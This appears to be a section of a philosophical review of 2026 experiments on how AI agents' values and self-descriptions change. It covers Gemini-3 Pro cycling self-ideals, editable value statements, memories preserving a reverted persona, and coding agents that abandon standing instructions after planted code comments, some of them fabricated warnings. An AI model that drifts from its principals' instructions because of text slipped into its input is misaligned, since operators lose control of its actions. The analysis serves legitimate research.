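When Gemini-3 Pro tried to become happier, it adopted something like a series of self-effacing standards, which are standards that recommend their own replacement. In one run it described itself as a Weaver, then as a Gardener because a tapestry is dead and does not grow, and then as a Resonator because gardening involves too much responsibility. Three rounds later it returned to the Weaver. Each ideal gave the model a reason to adopt another, but the reasons led in a circle, so the replacement a standard recommends need not be an improvement.

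The exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only three runs. Hidden instructions from the companies may explain some of the differences between models. Newer models have since replaced all six.

### Value statements that an agent can edit

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied what agents did as well as what they wrote about themselves. Their agents used Claude Opus 5, a more recent model, to improve a computer program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. Some agents received a short value statement to guide the choices that the task left open, in one of four versions based on Schwartz's theory. The openness version told the agent to prefer bold changes, and the conservation version told it to prefer proven methods. Other agents received either no values or irrelevant text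 of about the same length.

Across six kinds of task, agents with the openness statement did better on average than agents without values, and those with the conservation statement did worse. The difference was greatest on a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, where all ten openness runs scored higher than all ten conservation runs. The statements also changed the kind of program the agents wrote. Every openness program could search freely among shapes, while every conservation program built its shapes from columns.

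In these runs, the researchers' software restored the original statement before each session. In a variation on the polygon problem, agents could edit the statement and keep their changes from one session to the next. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores of the six groups then shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000.

| Starting values | Average score with fixed values | Average score with editable values |
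|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The scores do not measure how similar the agents' statements became, so they do not establish that the agents gave up their assigned values and moved towards a common set. In a preliminary reading, the edited statements were several times longer than the originals and mostly about the task.

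Another experiment suggests that the wording alone could have lowered the openness score. The researchers rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules and as a list of outcomes to weigh. Both versions kept the same priorities but were about a third longer. Average scores fell to 559,659 and 561,063, close to the score of the agents that had edited their own statement. So an agent might have done worse because it wrote a clumsier statement of the same values. The evidence that editing helped the conservation agents is also fairly weak, since a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty and the researchers compared six groups.

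The statements were guidance about how to get a good score, and probably not the agents' final values. The aim of getting a good score stayed the same throughout. Bostrom's argument allows an agent to change its methods in this way, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes his argument. The openness agents' scores went down, so they did not choose better methods.

Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values, and the scores on this task support that conclusion. But a high score on a polygon problem does not show that boldness is a good value to have.

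### Putting an old self-description back

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether an agent that has changed its description of itself returns to its old behaviour when somebody reverses the change. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited version, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store these encounters in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

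The agent answered five questions, such as whether to install a security patch on incomplete information. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The scores averaged 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the edited description and memories. After Tallam restored the original description, the scores still averaged 5.4, so about two thirds of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

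This resembles de Bruin's smoker, who sincerely decides to quit but keeps smoking. Changing how one describes oneself may not undo what one learned under the earlier description. But the agent's memories also contained evidence that its users liked quick answers, so it may have kept answering quickly to please them. In that case, the memories had changed what it knew about its users but not its values. The experiment was also small, with one older model and five questions.

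Tallam followed it with a pilot study of two other models, also since superseded. The pilot used ten questions and measured how far the meaning of each answer was from a baseline, the answer given under the original description without memories. After Tallam restored the original description, the answers were still about 80 per cent as far from the baseline as they had been with both the edit and the memories.

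Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot show whether memories carried the change forward or whether any text added to a model's input would have had a similar effect. The design seems to favour the second explanation. The "memories" were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and they were the same whichever description the model had. Since the models kept no other record between answers, nothing they received after the restoration depended on the earlier edit, so the edit cannot have caused the remaining difference. A better experiment would let an agent form memories under each description, then give each set to agents with the original description and compare the agents.

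### Drift under pressure

In the experiments described so far, either the model or the researcher deliberately changed a description or a list of values. An agent can also stop acting on an instruction without anyone deciding to change it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction was to pass on user records without anonymizing them, so that analysts would have complete data. In some runs, the researchers added code comments that argued for the opposite choice, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to an urgent legal warning.

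Without comments favoring privacy, GPT-5 mini almost always followed the instruction to share complete records. With them, it broke the instruction in nearly every task. When instructed to save time by skipping a security check, GPT-5 mini complied at first, but under pressure from comments favoring security, it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs by the ninth task. Comments that argued against privacy or security usually had much less effect. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted away from privacy when the comments urged it to keep the data complete.

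The agents' values may not have changed. Training had probably made GPT-5 mini favour privacy and security before it received any of these instructions, so its apparent drift away from the instruction may be the persistence of an older value. This fits the idea that agents tend to keep their values, but only loosely, because GPT-5 mini readily shared the records when nobody objected. Whatever preference it had for privacy was not enough by itself to prevent that.

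The comments also gave the agents new information. According to one, outside auditors had found a critical problem with unprotected personal data, and the company could face large fines. A conscientious human programmer who read this might stop sharing the records even if her values stayed the same, because she would think she had discovered a new reason. Such comments are also an example of the social pressure McGeer describes, and they carry the danger Sterelny saw in it. Anyone who can edit the code could invent a security warning to make an agent disobey its legitimate instructions.

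Researchers also have to check that an agent was acting on a value before they can claim that the agent drifted from it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned values to 1,200 simulated people and had them discuss subjects such as retirement and the cost of university. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while between 2 and 7 per cent drifted after repeated conversations. Researchers who measured only the end of the conversations could have mistaken many of those early failures for drift. Saebo and colleagues avoid this problem with the user records because GPT-5 mini followed its instruction when there was no pressure.

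A further experiment could help distinguish a change in values from a response to information. Once an agent had started protecting the records, the researchers could tell it that the auditors' warning was forged and that nobody had found a problem. If it went back to sharing them, the warning had probably changed only its beliefs. If it kept protecting them, something more lasting might have changed, though the agent might also doubt the correction. Psychologists could test people the same way by asking whether someone who took up a cause because of a false report still cares about it after learning the truth.
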